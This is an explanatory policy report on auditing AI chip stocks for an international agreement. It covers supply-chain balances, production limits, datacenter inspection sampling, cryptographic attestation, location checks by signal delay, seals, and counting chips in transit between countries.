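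1,432,000 − 32,000 − 1,385,000 = 15,000.

They might instead find that all 1,500 servers went to one company that has declared no datacenter, which would be a good reason to ask for an inspection.

Totals can also match when chips have been swapped. A state could divert 15,000 declared chips and replace them with 15,000 secretly imported ones. The count would be right, but the serial numbers would not match the records. To catch this, auditors would need an itemised list for every site. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes such a list, modelled on the inventories that nuclear facilities send to the IAEA. It would cover a datacenter's chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment, and would stay confidential. Krawec considers the idea hard to implement for now because no international body has the power to demand the lists.

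Each side would also have to submit its figures before seeing the other's. If the inspected state saw the sellers' records first, it could declare exactly the 312,000 chips that the verifier already knew about and leave out any others.

Auditors would naturally start with sellers' records to find chips that companies bought before an agreement. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about a proposed deal between the United States and China, predicts that most existing chips will be in enormous datacenters that are hard to hide. Auditors would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other companies.

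Auditors can't match purchases, sales and stocks using public information, because it covers only a small share of the chips that buyers hold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiles public data on more than 500 AI computing clusters and finds that they account for only 10–20% of the total computing performance implied by estimates of chip production and sales. Epoch AI reports that, as of early 2025, the dataset covered 43% of Meta's computing power, none of Apple's, and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. With gaps this large, a chip missing from the data is far more likely to be unreported than deliberately hidden.

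### Checking production against wafers, memory and packaging

Purchases from abroad have a seller's figure to compare with, but the 200,000 chips in the production line come from the state's own factories. Auditors can check them against the parts that went in. A plant cannot produce more chips than its scarcest input allows:

greatest possible output = the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging capacity), multiplied by the share of chips that survive packaging.

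Suppose the chip has one die and five memory stacks, like the usual H100. The fab processed 5,000 wafers with room for 63 dies each, and 70% of the dies worked, which gives 220,500 good dies. The packaging plant used up 1,050,000 memory stacks, enough for 210,000 chips. It had the capacity to package 240,000. Memory is the scarcest input, and if 97% of chips survive packaging, the greatest possible output is

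210,000 × 0.97 = 203,700.

The state declared 200,000 chips, so the auditors have 3,700 possible chips to ask about. They should also ask to see the 10,500 good dies for which there was no memory. If those dies are no longer in storage, someone may have packaged them elsewhere with 52,500 undeclared memory stacks.

The plant might explain the 3,700 by saying that more chips failed than expected. Epoch AI points out that a packaging failure can ruin both the die and the memory, so a false claim about failures would have to fit the records for both. For 3,700 extra failures, the plant should be able to account for 3,700 spoiled dies and 18,500 spoiled memory stacks.

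Auditors have to compare figures from the right dates, because the parts go in weeks before anyone sells the chip. Epoch AI assumes that the fab finishes the wafer about ten weeks before the sale, and that the memory and packaging follow about two weeks later. It therefore assigns roughly 77% of the dies in one quarter's sales to the quarter before. If a company sold 100,000 single-die chips in the first quarter and 130,000 in the second, it would have used about

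0.23 × 100,000 + 0.77 × 130,000 ≈ 123,000 dies

in the first quarter. An auditor who compared dies and sales within that quarter would think 23,000 chips had gone missing, when the company was simply growing.

Makers may also hold finished chips for months. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. Company accounts value these chips at their production cost, which can be a small fraction of the selling price. In its notes on chip sales, Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. A stock of B200s valued at $64 million in the accounts would therefore contain about 10,000 chips, but an auditor who divided by a selling price of $32,000 would count only 2,000.

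Outsiders already attempt these checks without company records, and their results give an idea of how accurate such estimates are. Epoch AI estimated how many of its most advanced wafers TSMC shipped in 2025 by dividing the company's revenue from them by an assumed price of $20,000 each. Its quarterly figures were 4% to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Estimates that start from datacenters can be much further off. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, partly from satellite images of two large sites and assumptions about their share of the total. Amazon then said that it had a little over 1.4 million. Auditors could remove most of the error in the wafer estimate by using the fab's own logs, and the error in the chip count by using a list of serial numbers.

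The checks should work best when the industry is short of capacity. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that chip production is becoming the tightest limit on how fast AI companies can expand. When every packaging line is full, a secret batch of chips has to displace a customer's order, and that customer has records of what it ordered and when the chips arrived. If lines were idle, a plant could make extra chips without delaying any orders.

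### Power, floor space and money

The IAEA also compares what states report and what inspectors find with a third group of sources, including published information and tips from other governments. Krawec thinks the system works because these sources overlap, and recommends the same approach for AI. For chips, the third group could include a country's electricity use, the size of its datacenters and its spending on them. These figures can expose a large lie but are too imprecise to resolve a difference of 15,000 chips.

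Total electricity use would be a poor way to find the 15,000 missing chips. In the earlier example, 5,000 H100s drew 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the supporting equipment. At that rate, the 1,385,000 chips in the physical count would draw about 1,660 megawatts. If the verifier could measure this to within 5%, the margin of error would be 83 megawatts, or about 69,000 chips, while the missing chips would draw only 18 megawatts. Electricity is more informative about a single site. If a datacenter declared 5,000 chips and drew 12 megawatts instead of 6, its operator would have to explain the difference. Even there, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and that a state could disguise a datacenter's consumption or build the datacenter inside a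 power plant. Electricity measurements would also miss chips stored switched off in a warehouse.

Floor space only sets an upper limit on how many chips a hall can hold. A rack with four eight-chip servers holds 32 chips, while one of Nvidia's newer racks holds 72. A hall with 1,000 racks could hold 32,000 or 72,000 chips, depending on the type of rack and on how much power and cooling the hall has.

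Spending records have the same problem of scale. According to Epoch AI, Huang said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million chips of the H100's generation, an average of $25,000 each. At that price, the 500,000 chips the state made or imported in the example would cost $12.5 billion. The 12,000 undeclared ones would cost $300 million, or 2.4% of the total, which is less than the uncertainty in the average price. Company budgets also cover much more than chips. CNAS puts the planned capital spending of five large American technology companies at almost $700 billion for 2026. Most of that is for AI infrastructure, which includes buildings and power supplies.

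Individual payments are easier to use than totals. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could require banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware, then compare those purchases with customs data. A $300 million payment to a server maker from a company that has declared no chips would stand out. The buyer could evade this check by splitting the purchase among shell companies, as Wasil and colleagues expect.

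### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

Most differences would probably have ordinary explanations. Auditors need to know these explanations well, both to avoid false accusations and to recognise when a state is using one as an excuse.

Some mismatches come from counting different things under the same name. Epoch AI notes that when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million of its newest processors, he was counting dies, and each finished chip had two of them. Customs records can differ in a similar way. If a seller ships a server's circuit boards and chassis separately, the exporting country may list them as parts and the importing country as complete machines, so their totals won't match under either product code. Auditors may also miscount chips if they work from the price of a bundle that includes other equipment. Epoch AI cites one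 estimate that a complete eight-chip H100 server sells for about 38% more than its eight chips, so dividing the server's price by the price of a chip would give about 11 chips instead of 8.

Other mismatches come from chips that move more than once. Suppose a customer returns 100 faulty servers, each with eight chips, and receives 100 new ones. The seller has shipped 1,600 chips but the customer has only 800, and the auditors need the return paperwork to see why. Repairs can also cause mismatches in serial numbers, because a technician may replace a faulty board with one from a different production batch. If the repair shop is abroad, the old board also appears in the records as an export. Resale within the country adds purchases to company books without adding chips to the national balance.

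Shared ownership and use also lead to double counting. Epoch AI notes that a technology company may own a datacenter jointly with its developer or with outside investors, and that AI companies often use chips belonging to a cloud provider. If every party with an interest in a site declared the chips there, auditors could count the same 10,000 chips three times. The agreement would have to name one party to declare them, presumably the site's operator.

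Records can also contain honest mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its estimates of who owns the world's chips after finding that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's share from the category for all other owners. The error had added about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. Those figures came from one small dataset. A national declaration would combine the books of hundreds of companies, so it could contain many more such errors.

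Each of these explanations, if true, should leave evidence elsewhere. A returned server has a credit note and a second shipping document, a repaired board should be in the repair shop's log, and a resold chip should be in another company's racks. An auditor can ask for the second record and, for a sample of cases, inspect the chip. Honest mistakes also tend to fall in both directions, whereas a state that is hiding chips needs errors that make its book stock too low. If ten corrections in a row reduced the number of chips the state was supposed to have, the auditors would have reason to be suspicious even if each one seemed plausible.

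### When buyer and seller falsify together

Matching the two sides' records won't reveal the 12,000 hidden chips if the seller also agrees to report 300,000, because the figures agree and the importing state's balance still comes to 15,000. But the seller also has to account for the chips it acquired. Suppose it is a server maker, and the chip designer's records show that it received all 312,000. The server maker then has to invent an explanation for the extra 12,000 in its own books. It could claim that it sold them to a second customer or scrapped them, but then that customer would have to show inspectors the chips, or the server maker would have to produce the scrap.

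Each lie therefore moves the gap into another company's books. The gap disappears only if every company back to the fab falsifies its records too, or if the chips are recorded as going to a holder that nobody inspects. The second is much easier, because a buyer in a country outside the agreement could sign for the 12,000 chips and send them on without any company earlier in the chain having to falsify a number.

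According to Epoch AI, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a pass-through company that then redirected the servers to China. In such an arrangement, the invoice, payment and delivery note can all match, because the pass-through company did buy the servers. To detect the diversion, an auditor would have to count the chips at that company's datacenter.

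Knowing whether the same person controls the buyer and the seller would also help auditors, because the two companies' matching records would then amount to only one piece of evidence. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that stricter checks on customers, including automated analysis of their supply chains, can uncover concealed owners.

Besides the two parties' own records, auditors can use those of carriers, customs offices, banks and sometimes the final user. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, used such records to look for restricted Nvidia chips in China. In Chinese government records covering about six months, it found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 of them as part of larger contracts. In Southeast Asian trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that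 went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Neither set of records depended on the original seller's honesty. But C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named and says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, so third-party records can prove that some chips were diverted but are a poor guide to how many.

Whether a record counts as independent also depends on which country is checking it. If China were checking an American declaration, it would rely on records from TSMC and the South Korean memory makers, whose home governments depend on the United States for security, and from Micron, an American company. Chinese auditors might reasonably want to examine the original test logs and packaging records rather than accept a summary.

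### When one state has the whole chain

A chip that never leaves the country where it was made is the hardest to audit, because every company that handles it answers to the same government and no foreign seller has records that auditors could compare with theirs.

Huawei's AI chips come close to this. Epoch AI has collected estimates of how many the company made in 2025. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000, and the investment research firm Bernstein about 700,000. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, about a quarter of the highest estimate, though Epoch AI thinks this may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. There is also no separate figure for purchases to narrow the range. Epoch AI (2026) uses its production figure for purchases too, assigning all of these chips to Chinese customers as a group because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere.

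The only records outside such a state's control are those of its fabs' foreign suppliers. Baker suggests checking what a fab buys, looking for machines and materials it has not declared, and watching the suppliers' sales for signs of a secret fab. But most of these supplies indicate only how many wafers a fab could process, not what it printed on them. If a fab switched 1,000 wafers from phone processors to a die the size of the H100's, it could get about 25,000 working dies at a yield of 40%, and its purchases might hardly change. The suppliers' records will also become less useful if the state learns to make the machines and materials itself.

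At that point the verifier has to create its own records. Baker describes putting instruments on the chip-making machines, or on their power supply, to log how much the machines produce, and permanently monitoring everything that leaves the fab. This would be far more intrusive than reading invoices. It would also need to extend to packaging, since a wafer recorded leaving the fab can still be made into undeclared chips. Engineers who run a production line know what it makes even if the official log is wrong, and Scher and Thiergart add that interviews and whistleblower programmes could help to verify claims about chip production.

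A state with a closed supply chain could edit its books, but it would still risk being caught if it had to give the verifier every chip's serial number soon after production. It could not add numbers later without drawing attention to them, so a single chip with an unlisted number, found in a repair shop or on the second-hand market, would be evidence of undeclared production. The verifier could not tell from one chip how many others there were, but would have grounds to demand access to the fab.

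## How would inspectors count the chips in a datacenter?

The physical count in the example came to 1,385,000 chips. To reach such a number, inspectors would take each operator's own list of its chips, check a random sample of the entries by hand, and accept the rest of the list if the sampled entries were accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical ways to enforce AI rules, says governments could start on-site inspections now, but that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

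### The visit

Before the visit, the operator files a list of its halls, racks and servers, with the serial number and position of every chip. Under the procedure IAPS has set out for inspections under US export controls, the operator would also provide a floor plan or rack map, logs showing when the chips arrived, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. Datacenters that hold a general authorisation to receive controlled chips must already keep inventory logs and report to the US government twice a year.

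The operator has to file the list before it learns which chips the inspectors want to see. Baker recommends inspections at short notice and random times, and suggests that datacenters keep every chip for a minimum period after receiving it. Otherwise an operator could explain missing chips by claiming that it had just sent them elsewhere.

On arrival, the inspectors check the staff against the names they received. They also post someone at the exits of the halls and the building, so that the operator can't move chips out of a room before the inspectors get there, or carry chips from a hall they have checked into the next one, where they would count twice. The inspectors then walk through the building with the floor plan. The IAEA does the same at nuclear plants, and Baker and colleagues think the practice could reveal hidden rooms full of undeclared chips.

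The inspectors' own software then picks serial numbers at random from the list, and the staff lead the inspectors to the right racks. A technician moves each server's work to other machines, then shuts the server down and opens it. In an H100 server, the eight chips sit under large heat sinks, so the inspectors mostly see boards and labels. They count the chips, compare the printed serial numbers with the list and look for signs that someone has replaced a sticker. IAPS also proposes that they test whether the equipment works, because smugglers have allegedly shown inspectors dummy servers with copied labels.

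The technician then restarts the server, and the inspectors verify each chip's identity electronically. They photograph the server, with the time and place embedded in the image, and put a numbered seal on the server. Their report lists every discrepancy along with the operator's explanation.

On the return visit, the inspectors check the seals, review any camera footage and compare the repair log with the changes they find. They draw a new random sample from the whole list, including the servers they opened last time. Otherwise, the operator could remove chips from those servers without being caught.

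### Why a label is weaker than a key

An operator can forge a serial number, whether it appears on a label or in the server's software. Recent AI chips also contain a secret cryptographic key, which is harder to forge, and a certificate in which the designer vouches for the key. In a process called attestation, the inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the inspector verifies the signature using the certificate. The operator cannot reuse an earlier answer because the number is new each time, and knowing the serial number does not help anyone forge the signature. IAPS suggests screening chips by serial number first and then confirming the results with attestation, which takes more time and requires the chip to be switched on. Inspectors would therefore need a test bench for chips in storage. Without one, they could check only the labels.

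Attestation is reliable only if the answer comes from the server in front of the inspectors. If inspectors send their question over the operator's network, a chip in another city could reply. They would do better to connect their own computer directly to the server and unplug its other cables.

The chip's designer also has to be honest. Nvidia vouches for its own keys, as Huawei would for its own, so either company could help its government by certifying a device that is not an AI chip. Inspectors could guard against this by giving the server a calculation that it would need eight working chips to finish in the time allowed.

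Finally, the key must never leave the chip. If a state extracted it, a cheap device in the declared rack could answer as if it were the chip, while the real chip ran somewhere else. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that Nvidia did not design its security system to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, and that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might be able to extract the keys. Nobody has published the cost of doing this to thousands of chips. A state hiding 15,000 chips would have to attack each one, unless it found a weakness they shared.

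Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical differences instead. Their program makes the processor blocks in a chip race each other to increase a shared counter. The order in which the blocks succeed differs from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint. The inspector chooses the starting conditions, so the operator cannot replay an old result. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. With one run per chip, a check of 299 genuine chips would still produce three or four false alarms. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, travel and heat up, or that a computer could not imitate them. Someone would also have to record each chip's fingerprint while the chip was known to be genuine. For chips already in use, that means during the first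 inspection.

A more secure option is to fit existing chips with a separate security processor inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

### How many chips to check

Suppose that a fraction f of the chips on the list are missing. A chip chosen at random is present with probability 1 − f, and n chips chosen at random are all present with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

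p = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ,

and the sample needed to reach a given p is

n ≈ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f).

If 1% of the chips are missing and the inspectors want a 95% chance of finding one, n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so they have to check 299 chips.

| Share of chips missing | Sample for 90% chance | Sample for 95% chance | Sample for 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
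| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock, so 299 checks work as well for a million chips as for 50,000. In the earlier example, 15,000 of the 1,400,000 chips that should have been in place were missing. If the inspected state had claimed that all of them were there, about 280 checks spread across the country would have had a 95% chance of exposing the claim, but they would not have shown how many chips were missing.

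Baker used a version of this formula to estimate how many chips inspectors would have to examine worldwide. They would need to examine about 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 from a stock of 2.5 billion, which is deliberately far larger than the real stock. For the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world at the end of 2025, the same formula gives about 4,600 checks.

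These figures assume that inspectors pick chips at random from the whole list. Checking every chip in a few racks would be quicker, but inspectors could easily miss the problem if the missing chips all came from the same few racks. Suppose an operator has emptied 1% of its racks. Inspectors who open 10 racks of 32 chips each would check 320 chips, more than the formula requires, but their chance of picking an empty rack would be below 10%. The same problem arises if inspectors visit only a few of a country's datacenters.

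The formula also assumes that the inspectors recognise a missing chip when they check for it. If they mistake half of the dummies for real chips, they need 598 checks instead of 299 for the same chance of success when 1% of the chips are missing. If they read only labels and the forged labels are perfect, no sample is large enough.

At small sites the formula overestimates the number of checks needed, because it allows for choosing the same chip twice. If one chip is missing from a site with 1,000, the formula gives 2,995 checks, but checking 950 different chips would give a 95% chance of detecting that it is missing.

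Some chips will be missing for legitimate reasons, such as hardware failure. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, a datacenter with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. If each faulty chip left its slot empty for a month, about 38 slots would be empty on any given day. Inspectors looking for very small losses would find some of these gaps and need the repair log to explain them.

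Inspectors cannot find undeclared chips by sampling from the list. Inside a declared datacenter, they can also pick chips they see in the halls and look them up on the list, count the chips in each room, and search the offices and storerooms. Baker includes all of these checks in a separate type of inspection for undeclared items. To find buildings that the state has not declared at all, the verifier still depends on sellers' records and tips.

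### Locating chips by signal delay

Visits are slow and expensive, so several researchers would rather have chips report where they are. GPS is poorly suited to this because its signals are easy to fake and, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, too weak to get through datacenter walls. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that measuring signal delay would be less precise than GPS but much harder to falsify.

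In this method, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 150 km × delay in milliseconds,

because the signal has to go there and back. A reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Several servers in different places give several circles, and the chip has to be where they all overlap.

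The method can prove that a chip is near but not that it is far away, because a slow reply might also come from a nearby chip on a congested network. In a test on one cloud machine, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) obtained timings from 30 of 48 measuring points around the world. Together the timings ruled out 9 of 11 false locations, which would be useful against a claim that a chip was on another continent. But the smallest circle in which the timings could place the machine had a radius of 3,168 km, and a circle of that size around Singapore includes Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

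Landmark servers close to the datacenters would work better. IAPS estimates that a network of 100 to 500 servers, at about $25,000 each per year, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the software for the chips. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, concluded in September that using signals would be cheaper than the other options in the proposed US Chip Security Act, which are site inspections and sworn statements by companies.

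Part of the technology is already in use. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia sells datacenter operators a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* describes how the tool collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the certificate built into each chip and sends them to Nvidia. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool and would visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the world's stock. Nvidia has not announced penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now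 comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported American chips. Congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but it is not yet law. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

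A cheater could defeat the timing in several ways. A verifier might assume that ordinary internet routes carry signals at half the speed of light and conclude from a 10-millisecond reply that the chip is within 750 km. But signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a chip on a direct private line could reply just as quickly from 1,000 km away. A state could also take over a landmark server or extract a chip's key.

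Physical fingerprints would remove the dependence on keys but make it harder to use timing to limit how far away a chip could be. Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds to run. An operator who ran it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip about 2,900 km further away by fibre.

For an agreement between rival states, the imprecision of location checks matters more than any of these tricks. Export officials mainly want to know whether a chip has left the country it was shipped to. A treaty inspector also needs to know whether the chip is in the declared datacenter or in a secret one 200 km away. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says location checks would typically be accurate only to the country level, though they could be very precise if the landmark were close to the chip. A verifier could put a landmark inside the datacenter, but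 every millisecond of uncertainty in the chip's response time would still add 150 km to the possible distance. To place the chip within 150 metres, the verifier would need to know the response time to within a microsecond.

Chips that are in transit, switched off or cut off from outside networks cannot respond to remote checks. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, points to on-site audits as the alternative for datacenters with no outside connection. Remote checks would therefore be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. If 2,000 chips at one site stopped responding on the same day, the verifier would have a good reason to visit.

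### Seals and cameras between visits

A seal shows whether someone has opened a server or rack since the last inspection, but not what they took out. Ordinary maintenance would also break seals. At the replacement rate from the supercomputing centre, technicians would have to open about one in 28 eight-chip servers each year to replace a chip, but more than one in four 72-chip racks. Seals on individual servers would therefore give fewer false alarms than seals on whole racks, though inspectors would have many more to check. Operators would have to film each repair or wait for an inspector before starting it.

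Cameras can record who removed a server and when. Most datacenters have security cameras, but the operator controls the footage. For remote video inspections, IAPS wants cameras that hold their own cryptographic identity and record the time and place, each within view of another camera so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. The IAEA's cameras are not sold commercially, and IAPS could not confirm that the best commercial model it found records time and place. Laser scanners could add a virtual fence around the racks, so a cheater would have to fool both kinds of sensor at once. Neither cameras nor scanners can detect what is inside a closed server, so the chips have to be genuine when the recording starts.

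Live video could also replace some visits. Staff would carry a camera through the halls while an inspector told them where to go, which rack to open and what code to hold up. Unpredictable instructions would make it harder to substitute an AI-generated video, but IAPS still rates the method below an in-person inspection.

IAPS also proposes asking owners to send in specific, randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. The US government would receive them at an embassy or consulate, check them and return them. This works well against a smuggler who has shipped the chips to another country, but a state that has hidden chips elsewhere on its own territory could probably retrieve the requested ones in time.

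### What operators would resist

The most direct burden of an inspection is lost computing time. Baker assumes that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, 299 checks at a site with 100,000 chips would reduce one day's output by about 30%. Military sites and AI companies would probably object more to inspectors opening servers, photographing racks and leaving cameras behind, because this could reveal how they build their systems and who their customers are.

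Remote checks also meet resistance. Nvidia worries that foreign customers will not trust chips that report to an American company. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's internet regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could let the United States access Chinese systems. Under a treaty, the two sides would need landmark servers and software that both had examined.

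*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests giving foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relying more on automated checks there. A government could accept this more easily, but these are the sites where the inspected state has the most control over the equipment, and so the best opportunity to extract keys or tamper with cameras before anyone visits.

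## How would chips in production and in transit be counted?

Even if inspectors visited every datacenter in the world on the same day, they would miss a large share of the AI chips. Some would be half-finished circuits on wafers in a fab, some would not yet have been packaged with memory, and others would be in boxed servers at an airport or crossing the Pacific. A government that wanted chips for a secret site might find it easier to take them at one of these stages than to remove them from a datacenter monitored by cameras.

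The number of chips outside datacenters follows from a simple formula, which queueing theorists call Little's law:

number in the pipeline = monthly output × months spent there.

Suppose factories finish 400,000 chips a month, and each chip spends four months in production and half a month in transit. At any time, there would be 400,000 × 4 = 1.6 million chips in production and 400,000 × 0.5 = 200,000 in transit. A count of the chips in datacenters would miss all 1.8 million.

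Public estimates give a rough idea of the real figures. In Epoch AI's estimates, the gap of 4 million H100-equivalents between chips sold and chips running at the end of 2025 represents three months of sales, or about 1.33 million a month. Epoch AI also assumes that the fab finishes a wafer about ten weeks before the sale, and the most advanced wafers spend roughly three months in the fab before that. A chip would therefore take about 5.3 months from the start of wafer processing to its sale:

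1.33 million × 5.3 ≈ 7.1 million H100-equivalents.

This estimate is too low because output was growing. The wafers then in the fabs were for chips that customers would buy in the first half of 2026, and the computing power sold doubles about every nine months. On average, these chips would sell about four months after the middle of the quarter used to calculate the monthly figure, by which time sales would be nearly 40% higher. The corrected estimate is almost 10 million H100-equivalents. Adding the 4 million that were sold but not yet running gives nearly 14 million that had entered production but were not yet running, compared with 16 million in operation. The cycle times are assumptions, and assuming two more weeks in production would add about 1 million.

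Auditors can also test a declaration by using the formula to calculate the average journey time. The state in the earlier worked example imported 300,000 chips in a year, or 25,000 a month, and had 20,000 in transit. If those were all imports, the average journey took 0.8 months, or about 24 days, which is plausible. A claim of 60,000 in transit would imply an average journey of 2.4 months, and the auditors would ask the state to explain it.

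Unfinished chips need their own accounts because nobody knows yet how many finished chips they will produce. Fabs usually move wafers in boxes of 25. For each box, auditors would do better to record 25 wafers at first, then replace that entry with the number of good dies after the wafer test, and finally with the number of chips after packaging.

### The cut-off problem

All parties would state their stocks as of the same cut-off date, but they could still disagree about who holds a chip in transit between them. Suppose the cut-off date is 31 December, and 1,000 servers containing 8,000 chips leave a factory on 28 December and arrive on 6 January. Under the sales contract, the buyer becomes the owner when the servers leave the factory. Whether the chips are counted once, twice or not at all depends on whether each company records the transfer when the servers leave or when they arrive.

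| Seller removes the chips at | Buyer adds the chips at | Who counts them on 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | Delivery | Neither |
| Delivery | Change of ownership | Both |
| Dispatch | Change of ownership | Buyer |
| Delivery | Delivery | Seller |

Only the last two combinations count each chip once, and the third does so only because this contract transfers ownership at dispatch. Other contracts transfer it when the goods are loaded onto a ship or reach the buyer.

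One rule that removes the gap is to keep every chip on the sender's account, marked as in transit, until the recipient signs for it and adds it to its own account, regardless of who owns the chip. The sending state, rather than the buyer, would then subtract chips in transit in the balance equation, because they would be in the sending state's book stock.

A rule based on dispatch would also count each chip once, but it would make the buyer's country responsible for chips that nobody there had seen. Under the receipt rule, the sender has a reason to chase a late delivery, and the chips move to the recipient's account when someone opens the shipment and checks it. However, a recipient could take the chips and put off signing, so the agreement would need a deadline for signing, perhaps one day after the carrier records the delivery.

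The parties also need to count up to the same moment. Midnight in London at the end of 31 December is 8 a.m. on 1 January in Taiwan. If Taiwanese plants closed their books at local midnight, they would leave out eight hours of shipments, or about 4,400 chips if they ship 400,000 a month.

### One shipment through three countries

Suppose a plant in Taiwan packages 8,000 chips, a company in Mexico builds them into servers, and a datacenter in Texas installs the servers. The chips move between accounts as follows.

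| Date | Event | Taiwan | Mexico | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December | Chips pass their final test | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 December | Plant sends them by air | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 December | Server maker signs for 7,992 | 8 | 7,992 | 0 |
| 29 December | 999 servers leave by lorry | 8 | 7,992 | 0 |
| 31 December | Cut-off | 8 | 7,992 | 0 |
| 3 January | Datacenter signs for 999 servers | 8 | 0 | 7,992 |

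The total is 8,000 on every line. At the cut-off, Mexico declares 7,992 chips in transit and the United States declares none, even if the buyer in Texas has already paid. The count is also the same if an American chip designer has owned the chips since they left the fab.

The eight missing chips stay on Taiwan's account until someone explains why they are missing. The plant may have packed one tray too few, in which case the chips are still on a shelf there. If they aren't at the plant, they were lost between its packing room and the server maker's unpacking room, so the investigators know which carrier to ask.

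### Notices, time limits and seals

The rule depends on paired notices. The sender files one at dispatch, listing the serial numbers, carrier, route and expected arrival date. The recipient files the other after checking the delivery. A computer can compare the two, and people need to look only at the pairs that don't match.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have governments announce each transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead, even within one country. The treaty's technical body would have to approve the transfer and could send inspectors to watch. For transfers between countries, both governments would agree with that body on the route, who holds the chips along the way and how the recipient confirms their arrival. Governments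 could report emergency transfers afterwards.

If 400,000 chips a month travelled in batches of 2,000 and each batch made three journeys, the technical body would have to approve 600 transfers a month, or about 20 a day, which seems manageable for a small office. The notice period need not delay shipments much, because manufacturers know months ahead roughly when their chips will be ready. The draft also calls for an updated register of chip clusters every 90 days, but 1.2 million new chips could arrive between updates, so the technical body would have to use the transfer notices to keep the count current.

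Baker suggests allowing AI chips only in declared factories, datacenters, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Without a limit, a state could list diverted chips as "in transit" for years. Suppose the limit is 10 days by air and 45 by sea. If no receipt has arrived by the eleventh day after a flight, the verifier asks the carrier where it last scanned the boxes and sends someone there. Even so, a thief has until the deadline before anyone is sure that something is wrong. An undeclared site with 5,000 chips needs 625 eight-chip servers, which weigh about 81 tonnes and would fit in a few lorries.

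Seals reduce the number of crates that people have to open along the way. The factory closes each crate with a numbered seal and lists the serial numbers of the chips inside, and each carrier signs for the crate and the seal. The recipient checks the seals and opens any crate with a broken one. The recipient also opens a random sample of the other crates, since a dishonest factory could have sealed an empty one.

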